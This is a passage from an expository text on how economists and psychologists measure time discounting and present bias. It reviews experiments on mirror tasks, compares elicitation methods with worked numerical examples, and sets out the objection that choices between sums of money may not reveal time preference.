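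A person who moves every answer toward a default can appear extremely impatient about the next month and fairly patient about the next seven years, even though her true discount rate is constant. She will also discount more when a period is divided into parts. Gabaix and Laibson's model doesn't predict this second effect, because its noise affects the value of the reward and not the way people handle the delay.

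Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested the idea by removing the delay. They asked 500 people to value sums of $40 to $52 due after up to seven years, and also to value sums that would be paid today after being shrunk by 4 percent a set number of times. For instance, a person might compare various sums today with $50 in twelve months, and then with $50 shrunk twelve times. The shrinking task has a correct answer, about $30.64 in this example. Each participant had a 20 percent chance of a bonus that could depend on one of their answers to this task. The delayed payments were hypothetical.

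When a sum shrinks in steps but is paid immediately, time preference, temptation and doubt about the future can't affect how people value it. Yet people undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, as they would if they discounted hyperbolically. In the delay task, the yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell by almost 6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the shrinking task, the implied rate fell by about 5 points for every twelve extra steps. These figures come only from the task each person did first, so practice at one task could not have affected answers in the other.

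People who gave low values in one task also tended to do so in the other. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers controlled for the number of months or steps. That is strong by the standards of this field, but it accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in answers. Other sources of variation between people in the delay task could include real differences in patience as well as random error.

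Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to the shrinking task and estimated the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85. The correct β was 1 because nothing in the task was delayed, so mistakes alone had produced what most researchers would read as clear present bias. The same method gave a β of 0.77 for real delays, so errors of this size could account for about two-thirds of the apparent bias.

#### Doubt and difficulty

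In a second experiment, 645 people valued hypothetical delayed payments and reported how sure they were that each answer reflected their true valuation. They expressed some doubt about three-quarters of their answers, and when the researchers repeated a question, 60 percent of the answers changed. Doubtful answers were more hyperbolic. As the delay rose from about one month to seven years, the implied discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had doubts and by a factor of 2 when they had none. Another 500 people showed a similar pattern when choosing between restaurant-delivery vouchers, which some of them received.

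Enke and colleagues then made the questions harder for another 302 participants. Some saw $40 written as $(4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12, others saw the dates written in a similar way, and everyone had only 25 seconds per list of choices. People became less sure of their answers and discounted more hyperbolically. The arithmetic and the time limit both made the task harder without changing what was on offer, but we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect.

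When answers showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, the discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as fast as it did in the other answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That is probably too strong, because people who are sure of their answers may also differ from others in other ways. Even answers given without doubt implied a β of 0.87, so some apparent bias remained.

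#### What the front-end delay test avoids

The researchers also tested for present bias by adding a front-end delay, which moved both payments four to six months into the future. In the delay task, this lowered the implied yearly discount rate by about 4 percentage points, as expected under present bias. In the shrinking task, adding the same number of steps to both options raised the implied rate by about 4 points. The front-end delay effect was no larger for people who doubted their answers or for harder questions.

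A front-end delay postpones both payments equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Someone who reacts too little to the length of a gap will therefore make much the same mistake with and without the delay, and comparing the two answers largely cancels it out. For this reason, Enke and colleagues advise researchers who study money to use front-end delays rather than infer β from the shape of the discount curve. Their front-end delay results suggest that present bias exists but is much smaller than the curve implies.

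If the rest of the hyperbolic pattern is a mistake, we have little reason to respect it as a preference. Enke and Graeber found that people who doubted their answers were twice as likely to change them when professional economists offered advice, which suggests that they didn't regard those answers as settled preferences.

### Whether people understood the tasks

The shrinking task is a mirror, a test that keeps the arithmetic of a decision but removes the feature that supposedly explains people's behavior. The main dispute about mirrors concerns risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with mirrors that involved no risk. In a lottery, for example, a participant might receive the contents of one box chosen at random from 100, ten of which contained $25. In the mirror, the participant received the average of all the boxes, $2.50, for certain.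 People usually overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, as prospect theory predicts. Participants made similar errors with the mirrors, so Oprea concluded that much of this behavior comes from the difficulty of the task and not from attitudes to risk.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on questions that checked their understanding. The median participant who made no mistakes valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21 percent of Oprea's participants had at least once valued a worse option above a better one, such as a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent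 chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

Simonsohn also explained how careless answers could produce the whole pattern. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will probably overvalue a mirror worth $2.50, because most of the scale lies above it, and undervalue one worth $22.50. People who answer carelessly in one task are likely to do so in the other, which would also create a correlation between the two tasks' results.

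In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer mistakes as they received feedback. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no mistakes in training, the average mirror valuation still erred in the direction of prospect theory, about three-quarters of all errors were in that direction, and mirror and lottery valuations were still correlated. These are reasonable objections to discarding most of the sample. But they don't rule out carelessness, because random answers would also err mostly in that direction, and they affect an average more than a median.

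In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with more than 4,000 new participants. When they made it obvious that the mirrors carried no risk, or considered only people who had understood the task, most of the similarity between lotteries and mirrors disappeared. They also questioned whether doubt is a sign of error. People often reported low confidence because they found two options about equally good or feared that a gamble would turn out badly, rather than because they thought they had chosen wrongly.

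This second criticism applies to the work on delay. Someone may be unsure whether $50 in seven years is worth $10 or $20 to her because she has no exact preference, in which case neither answer is a mistake. The first criticism applies less clearly, since Bernheim and colleagues studied only risk. A person can easily mistake a set of boxes for a lottery, but "$50 shrunk twelve times" mentions no dates, and people who did the shrinking task first didn't know that questions about delay would follow. If they had treated the steps as months anyway, we would expect the front-end delay to have affected both tasks in the same way, but it had opposite effects.

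Carelessness is harder to rule out. Random answers would make people appear to undervalue sums that shrink once or twice and overvalue sums that shrink eighty times, which is what Enke and colleagues found. They could accept that some answers were careless, because in their account a rough answer is itself a response to difficulty. But a person who clicks carelessly in an online survey might think hard about her pension. Researchers can separate the two explanations by offering a single choice instead of a long list, as George Wu did in a study of lotteries and mirrors that Simonsohn describes. Random answers to a single choice would split evenly, so if most people took $45 over $50 shrunk once, which is worth $48, random clicking could not explain it.

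## How discount rates are measured

Researchers usually measure a person's discount rate with a money-earlier-or-later task, in which she chooses between sums of money paid on different dates. Cohen and colleagues found such tasks in more than 60 percent of 222 papers on discounting. To calculate a rate from her choices, researchers must find her indifference points and make assumptions about the shape of her discount function and how much she values money. Different tasks, or different ways of scoring the same task, can produce very different rates for the same person.

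### Finding an indifference point

The most direct method is matching, in which the researcher asks what sum today would be as good as $50 in a year. Each question yields an exact answer. But it is complicated to set up payments so that answering honestly is in people's interest, and most studies that pay real money offer choices instead.

In the adjusting-amount procedure, each choice determines the immediate amount offered next. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that starts with a choice between $400 now and $800 after a delay. If the person takes the $400, the immediate amount falls by $200, and if she chooses the $800, it rises by $200. The later adjustments are $100, $50, $25 and $12.50. Suppose the delay is a year, and she takes $400 and then $200, turns down $100, takes $150, turns down $125 and takes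 $137.50. Her indifference point is between $125 and $137.50, so an outcome in a year has a weight of about 0.16. Finding one point takes six choices, so covering seven delays from one week to ten years takes 42.

A participant can exploit this procedure by pretending to prefer the $800, which makes the next immediate sum larger. Economists who pay people for their choices are therefore wary of it.

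Economists more often use a multiple price list, a series of choices shown in order. For example, a list might offer $50 in twelve months against $49 today, then against $47, $45 and so on. A person who takes $41 today but would rather wait than accept $39 has an indifference point of about $40. The list narrows the indifference point only to a range, so the researcher has to pick a value within it. Some people also switch back and forth, which leaves no single indifference point. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, note that commonly 10 to 50 percent of participants do this.

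The format of the questions affects the measured discount rate. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which price lists produced higher rates than two kinds of matching. In another study, choices between stated options predicted behavior outside the laboratory better than matching did, though the stated sums may have influenced people's answers.

Paying participants seems to matter less. Researchers who pay usually select one choice at random and pay it out on the promised date. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no difference in measured impatience between real and hypothetical rewards, but still advises economists to use real ones where they can.

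### From an indifference point to an annual rate

Suppose a woman is indifferent between $40 now and $50 in twelve months, and values money in proportion to its amount. Her discount factor for the year is 40/50, or 0.8. If the discount rate is defined as one minus the discount factor, her rate is 20 percent a year.

If the $50 is due in six months instead, 0.8 is her factor for half a year. At a constant rate, her factor for a full year is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and her annual rate is 36 percent. Under Mazur's hyperbolic model, the same answer gives a factor of 0.67 for a full year, so the payment would lose only 33 percent of its value to her.

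Under the finance formula, the 20 and 36 percent rates become 25 and 56 percent. Andreoni and Sprenger use this formula, so their reported rates are higher than they would be under the simpler definition.

### The Monetary Choice Questionnaire

The psychologist Kris Kirby developed a one-page questionnaire of 27 fixed choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. The later sum is $25 to $35 in nine of the choices, $50 to $60 in another nine, and $75 to $85 in the remaining nine.

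One question offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. On Mazur's hyperbola, the two are equally good when

55 = 75/(1 + 61k),

which gives k = (75/55 − 1)/61, or about 0.006 per day. Someone with a larger k should take the $55, and someone with a smaller k should wait.

Each of the other questions has its own threshold. Within each group of nine, the thresholds run from 0.00016 to 0.25, and each is roughly two and a half times the one before. Suppose a man takes the $55 and takes $69 today over $85 in 91 days (threshold 0.0025), but waits for $80 in 30 days instead of taking $54 today (threshold 0.016). If his other answers fit this pattern, his k is between 0.006 and 0.016. The usual estimate is the geometric mean of these two bounds, the square root of their product, which is about 0.01.

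Real answers are often less consistent. He might, for example, take the money today at the four lowest thresholds, wait at 0.006, take the money today at 0.016, and wait at the three highest. No value of k fits all nine answers. A k between 0.0025 and 0.006 fits eight of them, and so does a k between 0.016 and 0.041. The standard scoring method picks the range that fits the most answers and, if ranges tie, takes the geometric mean of their estimates. That again gives about 0.01, although a k of 0.01 fits only seven of his answers. Researchers should therefore report how consistent the answers were as well as the score.

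Scoring the three groups separately also shows whether someone discounts large sums less than small ones. But the questionnaire can't distinguish between people whose k is above 0.25, since they all always take the money today. It also can't detect negative discount rates, which describe people who would rather have a reward later. Lipman and Attema, in *A systematic review of unique methods for measuring discount rates*, found that only about a quarter of methods allow for them. They also point out that the questionnaire assumes Mazur's hyperbola, so it can't be used to test whether people discount hyperbolically.

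#### Why researchers use the logarithm of k

Researchers usually analyze the logarithm of the discount rate, k, because most people have a small k and a few have a very large one. Suppose three people have values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per day. Their average is 0.037, mostly because of the third person. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01, the middle value. Without the logarithm, a few very impatient people can also determine whether k appears to be correlated with income or smoking.

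Equal differences in k don't represent equal differences in behavior. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days. If k rises from 0.001 to 0.002, that time falls from 1,000 days to 500. If k rises from 0.101 to 0.102, it falls from 9.9 days to 9.8. On a logarithmic scale, the first change is much larger than the second.

### Area under the curve

Researchers can measure discounting without assuming a hyperbola by calculating the area under a person's indifference points, a method that Joel Myerson and colleagues proposed in 2001. They first divide each delay by the longest delay in the study and each indifference point by the delayed amount, so that both run from 0 to 1. Then they join the points with straight lines and add up the areas below them. Someone who doesn't discount scores 1, and lower scores mean steeper discounting.

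Suppose a woman gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to money due in one, three and ten years. On the rescaled axis, these delays are at 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The area of each strip is its width multiplied by the average of the weights at its two ends:

(0.1 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.295.

This calculation works for any set of indifference points, including those that fit no standard curve. Scores are also usually less skewed across people than k values, so they don't need a log transformation.

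However, the longest delays dominate the score. In the 42-choice procedure above, four of the seven delays are six months or less, and all four fall within the first 5 percent of the axis. If someone's weight at six months dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, her area would shrink by less than 0.03. A drop of 0.06 at three years would have about the same effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by spacing the delays evenly along the axis or using their logarithms, but then the score depends on which spacing they choose.

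The score also depends on the longest delay in the study. If the woman had answered only the one-year question, her area would have been 0.75 instead of 0.295. The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Someone who gives half weight to every future date scores about 0.5, and so does someone whose valuations fall in a straight line to zero. Researchers can't use the area to predict choices at delays beyond those tested, but they can use k to do so if the hyperbola is right. The method assumes no discount function, but it still treats $40 as exactly half as good as $80.

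### Allowing for mistakes

The methods so far treat a person's answers as exact, or simply count the ones that don't fit. A choice rule instead gives the probability of each answer. Ahn and colleagues use a standard one:

P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(V_later − V_sooner)))

Here V is the present value of each option, calculated from the hyperbola, and s measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. (They write s as β, but it is not the present-bias parameter.) When the two values are equal, she is as likely to wait as not. If s is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the option with the higher value.

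A woman whose k is 0.1 per day values $80 in ten days at $40 now. If her s is 0.1 per dollar and she is offered $50 now, she still has a 27 percent chance of waiting for the $80. If her s were 0.5, the chance would be less than 1 percent.

To estimate k, the researcher calculates how likely the person's answers would be under different values. Suppose she takes $50 over the $80 but waits for the $80 when the alternative is $35. With a k of 0.1 and an s of 0.1, these answers have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62, so the chance of both is about 0.45. With a k of 0.05 and the same s, the $80 is worth $53 to her now, and the chance of both answers is 0.36, so the first value fits better. A computer makes this comparison for many values of k and s, using all the answers.

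If the choice rule allows for inconsistent answers, one careless answer makes the estimate of the discount rate, k, less certain but doesn't rule out the right value. However, k can be hard to separate from s, the parameter for how consistently a person chooses. When Ahn and colleagues fitted the rule to students' answers from the adjusting-amount procedure, the estimates of k and of inconsistency had correlations of at least 0.47. An apparent difference in patience could therefore be partly due to how carefully people answered.

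### Tests that choose the next question

Some questions barely narrow down k because nearly everyone answers them the same way. For example, nearly everyone would wait a day for $800 instead of taking $10 now. An adaptive test is designed to pick the question that will be most informative about the person taking it.

The computer starts with a range of possible values for k and s and a probability for each. It then calculates how much each possible question is expected to reduce the uncertainty about k and s, and presents the one expected to reduce it most. After the answer, it raises the probability of the values that predicted it, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats. In the version Ahn and colleagues tested, the choice was always between an immediate sum and a delayed $800, and the computer chose the immediate sum and the delay.

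One study compared this test with the adjusting-amount procedure by giving each to 58 students twice on one day and twice again about a month later. All the choices were hypothetical. The study measured test-retest reliability with a statistic that requires the two scores to agree, not just to rise and fall together as in an ordinary correlation.

The adaptive test's reliability was 0.96 within the first visit and 0.98 within the second, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 for the adjusting-amount procedure. The difference in speed was larger. On the first visit, the adaptive test reached a reliability of 0.9 within seven choices, while the older procedure hadn't reached it after all 42. The adaptive test's reliability was 0.97 in 35 patients being treated for substance use disorders. Among 808 people recruited online, it reached 0.9 within 11 choices and 0.965 after 20. Ten to twenty choices take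 less than two minutes.

The adaptive test also gave more precise estimates for each student. On the first visit, the typical uncertainty in k was about 13 percent with the adaptive test and about 50 percent with the older procedure. For the online participants, who took the test in less controlled conditions, it was about 40 percent.

The reliability figures above 0.95 come from tests repeated on the same day, when people may remember their answers and the computer may soon ask nearly the same questions. When the tests were a month apart, the adaptive test's reliability was about 0.8. Ahn and colleagues also excluded people whose answers were highly inconsistent, including 71 of the 808 online participants, so the test may be less reliable in a group that hasn't been screened this way.

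Adaptive tests have problems too. The most informative questions are also the hardest, because the two options are almost equally attractive. A long run of them can be frustrating, so Ahn and colleagues mixed in some easy ones. A more fundamental problem is that the computer selects questions on the assumption that the person discounts hyperbolically. If she doesn't, the test can produce a very precise estimate of a discount rate that describes her poorly.

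A survey with less than two minutes to measure discounting can ask people how patient they are. Cheung reports that answers to one such question, from a large German survey, correlated only 0.15 with choices on a paid price list. Such questions may be adequate for comparing large groups, but they are a poor measure of any one person's discounting.

### Measuring curvature with gambles

Methods that infer discount rates from choices between sums of money can mistake utility curvature, such as the declining value of each additional dollar, for discounting. Suppose a woman values $40 now and $50 in a year equally. If the value of money to her is proportional to the amount, her discount factor is 40/50, or 0.80, and she discounts a payment a year away by 20 percent. If its value is instead the square root of the amount, her discount factor is √40/√50, or 0.89, and she discounts the payment by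 only 11 percent.

The size of the correction depends on how much other spending she adds the money to. If she adds each payment to $25 of ordinary spending that day, the $40 brings her √65 − √25 units of utility and the $50 brings √75 − √25, so her discount factor is 0.84. The more spending she takes into account, the closer the discount factor gets to 0.80, because the payment becomes a small change to a large total.

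Since the time choices alone can't show how curved her utility is, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, measured curvature with a separate set of choices between gambles. Their participants were Danish adults. The method has three steps:

1. Each person chooses between safer and riskier gambles in a list where the chance of the larger prize rises from row to row. The longer she sticks with the safer gamble, the more curved her utility appears to be. For example, someone who finds $25 for certain as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing behaves as if utility were the square root of money, since √25 is half of √100.
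2. She also completes a price list with payments at different dates.
3. The researchers find the curvature and discount rate that together best explain both sets of answers.

Andreoni and Sprenger report that accounting for the curvature of utility lowered the estimated discount rate for the Danish participants from 25 percent a year to 10 percent. The researchers in the Danish study added each payment to 118 kroner (about $25), the average daily consumption in Denmark, and estimated that utility rose with this total to the power of 0.259. This curvature is strong enough that doubling a person's total for the day would raise its utility by only about 20 percent.

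The correction is only valid if people value money in gambles the same way they value it at different dates. Someone might take the $25 because she likes certainty, even though an extra dollar is worth almost as much to her as the last one. *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) found evidence of such a preference by varying the risk attached to dated payments. The standard theory predicted choices well when the payments were risky but failed badly when some were certain, as if people valued certainty for its own sake. If so, gambles exaggerate curvature and the corrected discount rates are too low.

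### Dividing money between dates

Andreoni and Sprenger's alternative, the convex time budget, measures curvature without gambles. People receive 100 tokens and divide them between an earlier and a later date. In one question, each token is worth 16 cents on the earlier date or 20 cents on the later one.

If utility is proportional to money, a person should put all her tokens on whichever date gives the higher discounted total. Curvature gives her a reason to spread them out. Suppose her utility is c^α, where c is the payment and a lower α means more curvature, and that she ignores her other spending. Her best division is

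c₁/c₂ = (R × δ^d)^(−1/(1−α)).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the earlier and later payments, d is the delay between them, and R is how many later dollars she can get for each earlier dollar she gives up. If the earlier payment is immediate, β multiplies the expression in brackets.

When someone chooses equal payments on both dates, the extra return for waiting exactly offsets her discounting, so R × δ^d equals 1 whatever the curvature of her utility function. This is close to Samuelson's suggestion of finding the interest rate at which a person spends at an even pace. Suppose she chooses equal payments when R is 20/16, or 1.25. Her discount factor for the delay is then 0.8, and she has put about 56 tokens on the earlier date and 44 on the later one.

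A researcher can infer the curvature of her utility from how she responds to a better return. Suppose the value of each earlier token falls to 14 cents, which raises R to 1.43. She moves only about three tokens to the later date if her utility is the square root of money, but about 34 if α is 0.92, which makes her utility nearly proportional to money. A researcher can therefore estimate α, δ and β from the same task by varying the return, the delay and the date of the earlier payment.

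Andreoni and Sprenger gave 45 of these budgets to 97 students at the University of California, San Diego. The earlier payment came the same day, a week later or five weeks later, and the later payment came 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. They tried to make all the payments equally convenient and trustworthy. Whatever they chose, students received two checks in their campus mailboxes, in envelopes they had addressed themselves, and they were given a professor's business card in case a check failed to arrive.

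They estimated a discount rate of about 30 percent a year, or 23 percent by the simpler definition. They estimated α at 0.92, much closer to proportional utility than the Danish study's estimate. Their estimate of β was 1.004, which means no present bias, while the meta-analyses described earlier found a small bias for money. The careful payment procedures may have prevented a false appearance of present bias, but the students had not yet received even the "immediate" checks when they made their choices.

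#### Where the two corrections disagree

The same students also completed ordinary price lists and choices between gambles. The price lists gave a median discount rate of 137 percent a year when utility was assumed to be proportional to money. Using the gambles to correct for curvature in utility lowered the median to 33 percent, close to the result from the token task. The two methods reached similar rates for different reasons. The median α was about 0.51 in the gambles and 0.97 in the token task, and a student's curvature in one was almost unrelated to that in the other (correlation 0.07).

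If the token task's estimate of utility curvature (α = 0.97) is accurate, curvature can't explain why the price lists gave such high discount rates. Correcting for it lowers the price-list rate only from 137 percent to about 130 percent, while the median rate from the students' token choices was 41 percent. Most of the gap must come from some other difference between the two formats.

A person with an annual discount rate of 137 percent would accept about $18.40 now instead of $20 in five weeks, while a person with a rate of 41 percent would accept about $19.35. Over such short delays, a difference of less than a dollar can more than triple the annual rate. The spacing of the sums in a price list, or a tendency to round, could therefore change the measured rate substantially.

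Students' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at 0.42, so both methods captured some of the same differences between people. Andreoni and Sprenger also found that, compared with the token task, the price lists overstated discounting most for students who showed the most curvature in the token task. Curvature measured with gambles didn't predict the overstatement. These results favor the token task, but less strongly than they seem to, because the overstatement was measured partly from the token task.

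The convex time budget also has weaknesses. About 70 percent of all answers put every token on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never divided their tokens at all. This is consistent with utility being proportional to money, but people might also answer this way to keep the task simple. The results also depend on how much other spending the researcher assumes. In one version of the analysis, raising the assumed amount from zero to the students' average of $7.05 a day lowered the estimated discount rate from 37 to 25 percent and α from 0.90 to 0.71.

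Another method keeps both sums fixed and varies only the delays, as Mazur did with his pigeons. Each sum then has the same utility in every question, so the curvature of the utility function doesn't affect the comparison. But for the same reason, this method reveals only the shape of a person's discount function, not how steeply she discounts.

Lipman and Attema found that only about a third of the methods they reviewed correct for utility curvature. Cheung concludes that there is still no gold standard, and that the choice of method should depend on what the researcher wants to know. A short questionnaire may be enough to rank people by impatience, but estimating a rate for use in an economic model requires deciding how to handle curvature.

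| Method | What it yields | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | One exact indifference point per question | People can state their own indifference points accurately |
| Adjusting amount | A narrow range for the indifference point at each delay | People answer honestly and make no early mistakes |
| Multiple price list | A range for the indifference point, and a rate | People switch once; utility is proportional to money unless corrected |
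| Monetary Choice Questionnaire | An approximate k, and a count of inconsistent answers | Mazur's hyperbola; k between 0.00016 and 0.25; utility proportional to money |
| Area under the curve | A score from 0 to 1 | No discount function, but utility proportional to money; scores comparable only for the same delays |
| Choice rule | k, consistency, and the uncertainty in each | A particular discount function and pattern of errors |
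| Adaptive test | The same, from 10 to 20 choices | The same, since the assumed function also determines the questions |
| Price list with gambles | A discount rate and curvature | The same utility function for gambles and for dated payments |
| Convex time budget | δ, β and curvature from one task | A particular form of utility; a fixed amount of other spending |
| Fixed sums, varying delays | Whether the discount rate falls with delay | The utility of each sum is the same at every date |

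## What the tests do and do not reveal

Most estimates of discounting come from choices between sums of money, and some economists doubt that these choices show time preference at all. Cohen and colleagues set out the objection in detail. In outline, it runs:

1. Time preference concerns utility, and utility comes from consumption, such as meals and holidays, not from the arrival of a payment.
2. People do not have to consume money on the day they receive it.
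3. Anyone who can save and borrow at a market interest rate should choose the payment that is worth more at that rate, however patient or impatient she is.
4. So her choice between two payments need not show how she weighs utility at different times.

To see why patience should not affect the choice, suppose that people can save or borrow at 5 percent interest, and someone offers a woman $100 today or $110 in a year. Even if she cares only about today, she should choose the $110, because she can borrow almost $105 against it and spend that now. If the later payment were only $103, even a woman with no time preference should take the $100, which would grow to $105 in the bank. Both women should switch to the later payment once it exceeds $105, so an experimenter could infer the interest rate from their choices, but not how patient either woman is.

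The date of a payment may also have little to do with when people spend it. According to the standard economic theory of saving, a 20-year-old who receives an unexpected $100 should raise her spending by about $5 a year, or roughly a penny a day. Cohen and colleagues also consider a student who can't easily borrow but expects a good salary in two years. She should spend the money faster, but still only about 15 cents a day.

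People pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. The economists Coller and Williams suggested in 1999 that a person's choices still reveal her discount rate if the return she demands lies between those two interest rates. Cubitt and Read showed in 2007 that this inference can fail. Suppose a woman can save but not borrow, gets utility equal to the square root of the extra money she spends in a month, and gives next month a weight of 0.95. She can have $15 now or $20 next month. If she had to spend each payment on arrival, she would prefer the $20, since 0.95 × √20 is 4.25 and √15 is only 3.87. But she can spend half of the $15 now and half next month, which gives her √7.5 + 0.95 × √7.5, or 5.34. She therefore takes the $15. An experimenter who assumes she spends each payment on arrival will conclude that she gives next month a weight below 0.87.

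One solution is to reject the first premise and treat income itself as the source of utility. Cohen and colleagues say this is coherent but unusual, because economists normally explain saving by people's wish to spread their consumption over time. Yet nearly 90 percent of the papers in their survey assumed that people consume money when they receive it.

### How people spend what they receive

Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales recorded when participants in their experiment cashed their checks. More than half of those who took a check immediately, instead of a larger one two weeks later, waited more than two weeks to cash it. They probably didn't choose the early check because they wanted to spend the money at once.

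People's answers also change with their finances. Krupka and Stephens studied 1,194 people who answered questions about earlier and later money between 1972 and 1974. People demanded a smaller return for waiting when their household's finances improved. Over the whole period, the return they demanded rose by 35 percentage points, which Krupka and Stephens attribute to inflation and tighter budgets. Such a large change in time preference in two years would be surprising. In another study, low-income participants' present bias in money choices differed before and after payday, but their present bias in choices about work did not differ significantly.

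However, few people seem to behave like the woman who borrows against her $110. If everyone compared the options with a bank's interest rate, their answers would cluster around that rate, and it wouldn't matter whether an experimenter described a payment as delayed or sped up. But measured rates are often far above market interest, even for large sums. Warner and Pleeter studied more than 65,000 people leaving the American military, who could take a lump sum of about $25,000 to $50,000 or yearly payments that were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below 17 to 20 percent. About 90 percent of enlisted personnel and half of the officers took the lump sum. Some may have done so because the yearly payments required them to stay in a type of reserve role. A later study of military pensions, where this obligation played no part, found much lower rates.

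Many people also spend money much faster than the standard theory predicts. Households in the United States spent about 65 percent of their 2008 tax rebates within three months. People who receive food stamps consume 10 to 15 percent fewer calories by the end of the month than at the start. In their Danish study, Andersen and colleagues found that their model fitted best if people spent each payment on the day it came, but they had already assumed that people spend their winnings from gambles that way.

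These replies show that choices about money depend on more than the interest rate, but they don't show that time preference explains the difference. Someone might take the earlier payment because she doesn't notice that a 50 percent return in three weeks is far better than any bank offers.

Money tasks predict what people do outside the laboratory, which is one defense of using them, but Cohen and colleagues find that they usually explain less than 5 percent of the variation between people in that behavior. Some of this weak link could come from trust and financial knowledge, which can affect both how people save and how they answer the questions. A money task can therefore be useful for prediction without being a good measure of time preference.

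### Choices about food and work

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by offering things that people consume at a known time. In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and 51 percent of the choices were unhealthy, such as candy bars. A week later, just before handing out the snacks, the experimenters unexpectedly let people choose again, and 83 percent of the choices were unhealthy. Because the same people chose both times, many must have changed their plans.

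McClure and colleagues tested much shorter delays by giving thirsty people squirts of juice. About 40 percent chose the smaller squirt when it was available at once and the larger one came five minutes later. This fell to 30 percent when the experimenters delayed both squirts by ten minutes, and to 20 percent when they delayed both by twenty. The drop between ten and twenty minutes is easier to explain with a hyperbola than with β-δ, which predicts no further change once both rewards are in the future.

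Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared money with work directly. Their participants planned how much work to do in future weeks, and some could revise the plan when the time came. They tended to put work off, but changed their minds much less about money. Cohen and colleagues report the study's estimates of β as 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money. Some participants also chose to restrict their own later work schedules, as people who foresee their present bias might.

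People also discount many goods more steeply than money. Ubfal found that households in rural Uganda were less patient about sugar, beef and plantains than about money. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales found the same for chocolate, and discount rates for chocolate explained only 12 percent of the variation in discount rates for money. The objection to money tasks would lead us to expect this, since people can borrow money but can't borrow next week's relief from hunger.

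Tests with food and work have problems too. Utility curvature is probably greater for chocolate than for cash, since a third bar adds little pleasure while a third dollar is almost as useful as the first. If researchers ignore this, they will overestimate how steeply people discount chocolate. Participants can also compensate after they leave for what they ate or did in the experiment. Someone who eats ice cream in the laboratory may skip her afternoon snack, and someone who finishes a tedious task may take a long break.

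Beliefs about the delay can also affect the choice. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, children aged three to five could have a less preferred treat at any time or wait for the experimenter to return with a better one. The experimenter returned after 15 minutes but had not told the children how long the wait would be. A child who gave up after five minutes may have been impatient, or may have reasonably concluded that the wait would be long.

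### How far the result depends on the method

In *Individual Discount Rates* (2021), Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combined estimates from published laboratory and field experiments. The average reported rate was 80 percent a year, but after correcting for selective reporting, they estimated that the true average was 33 percent. Under the finance formula they use, a person with a rate of 80 percent would need $180 in a year to give up $100 now, while a person with a rate of 33 percent would need $133.

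Selective reporting can have such a large effect because researchers are suspicious of low estimates but not of high ones. Suppose the true rate is 33 percent, and three small experiments produce estimates of −27, 33 and 93 percent because of chance errors. The average of the three is correct. But a negative rate looks like a mistake, so the first result may go unpublished, which leaves an average of 63 percent. Researchers keep the 93 percent estimate because it is hard to say how high a discount rate must be to be absurd.

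Matousek and colleagues infer this bias because less precise estimates tend to be higher. They acknowledge that other features of the experiments might produce the same pattern, and fewer than two-thirds of the estimates came with enough information to calculate their precision directly. The 33 percent is still a better guide than the 80 percent, but it is an average over very different tests. The correction also doesn't show whether participants were expressing time preference or something else.

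The analysis compared 22 features of the studies. People were less patient about health and unusual rewards, such as vacations and kisses from movie stars, than about money. Matousek and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people can move money between dates more easily. Laboratory experiments gave higher discount rates than field experiments, and studies that used only students gave higher rates than those with mixed samples. However, Cohen and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which students and the general population had similar average rates.

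Paying people real money made no systematic difference to their discount rates. Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studies that compared real and hypothetical rewards, but most of these were too small to detect a moderate difference. Several had between 20 and 40 participants, and one had six. In one of these studies, people's discount rates for real and hypothetical money correlated at 0.92. The best of this evidence comes from Ubfal's study in Uganda, which had 449 participants and found no significant difference.

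Researchers can therefore use hypothetical rewards without much risk of distorting the average discount rate. But the same evidence means that real payment does little to answer the main objection to money tasks, because participants can still save the money they receive.

### Imagining a wait and sitting through one

Whether people actually experience a delay may affect their choices more than whether they actually receive the reward. In a study by Steele and colleagues, people made much the same choices whether they received real M&M candies or only imagined them, but they chose quite differently when they had to sit through the delays.

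In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, George, Moll and colleagues (2026) gave 226 people both kinds of test online. One was a survey of 12 choices between hypothetical rewards. In the other, participants had 20 minutes to collect points. They often had to choose between a smaller reward (two to eight points after one second) and a larger one (12 points after two to 16 seconds), and then waited for the one they chose.

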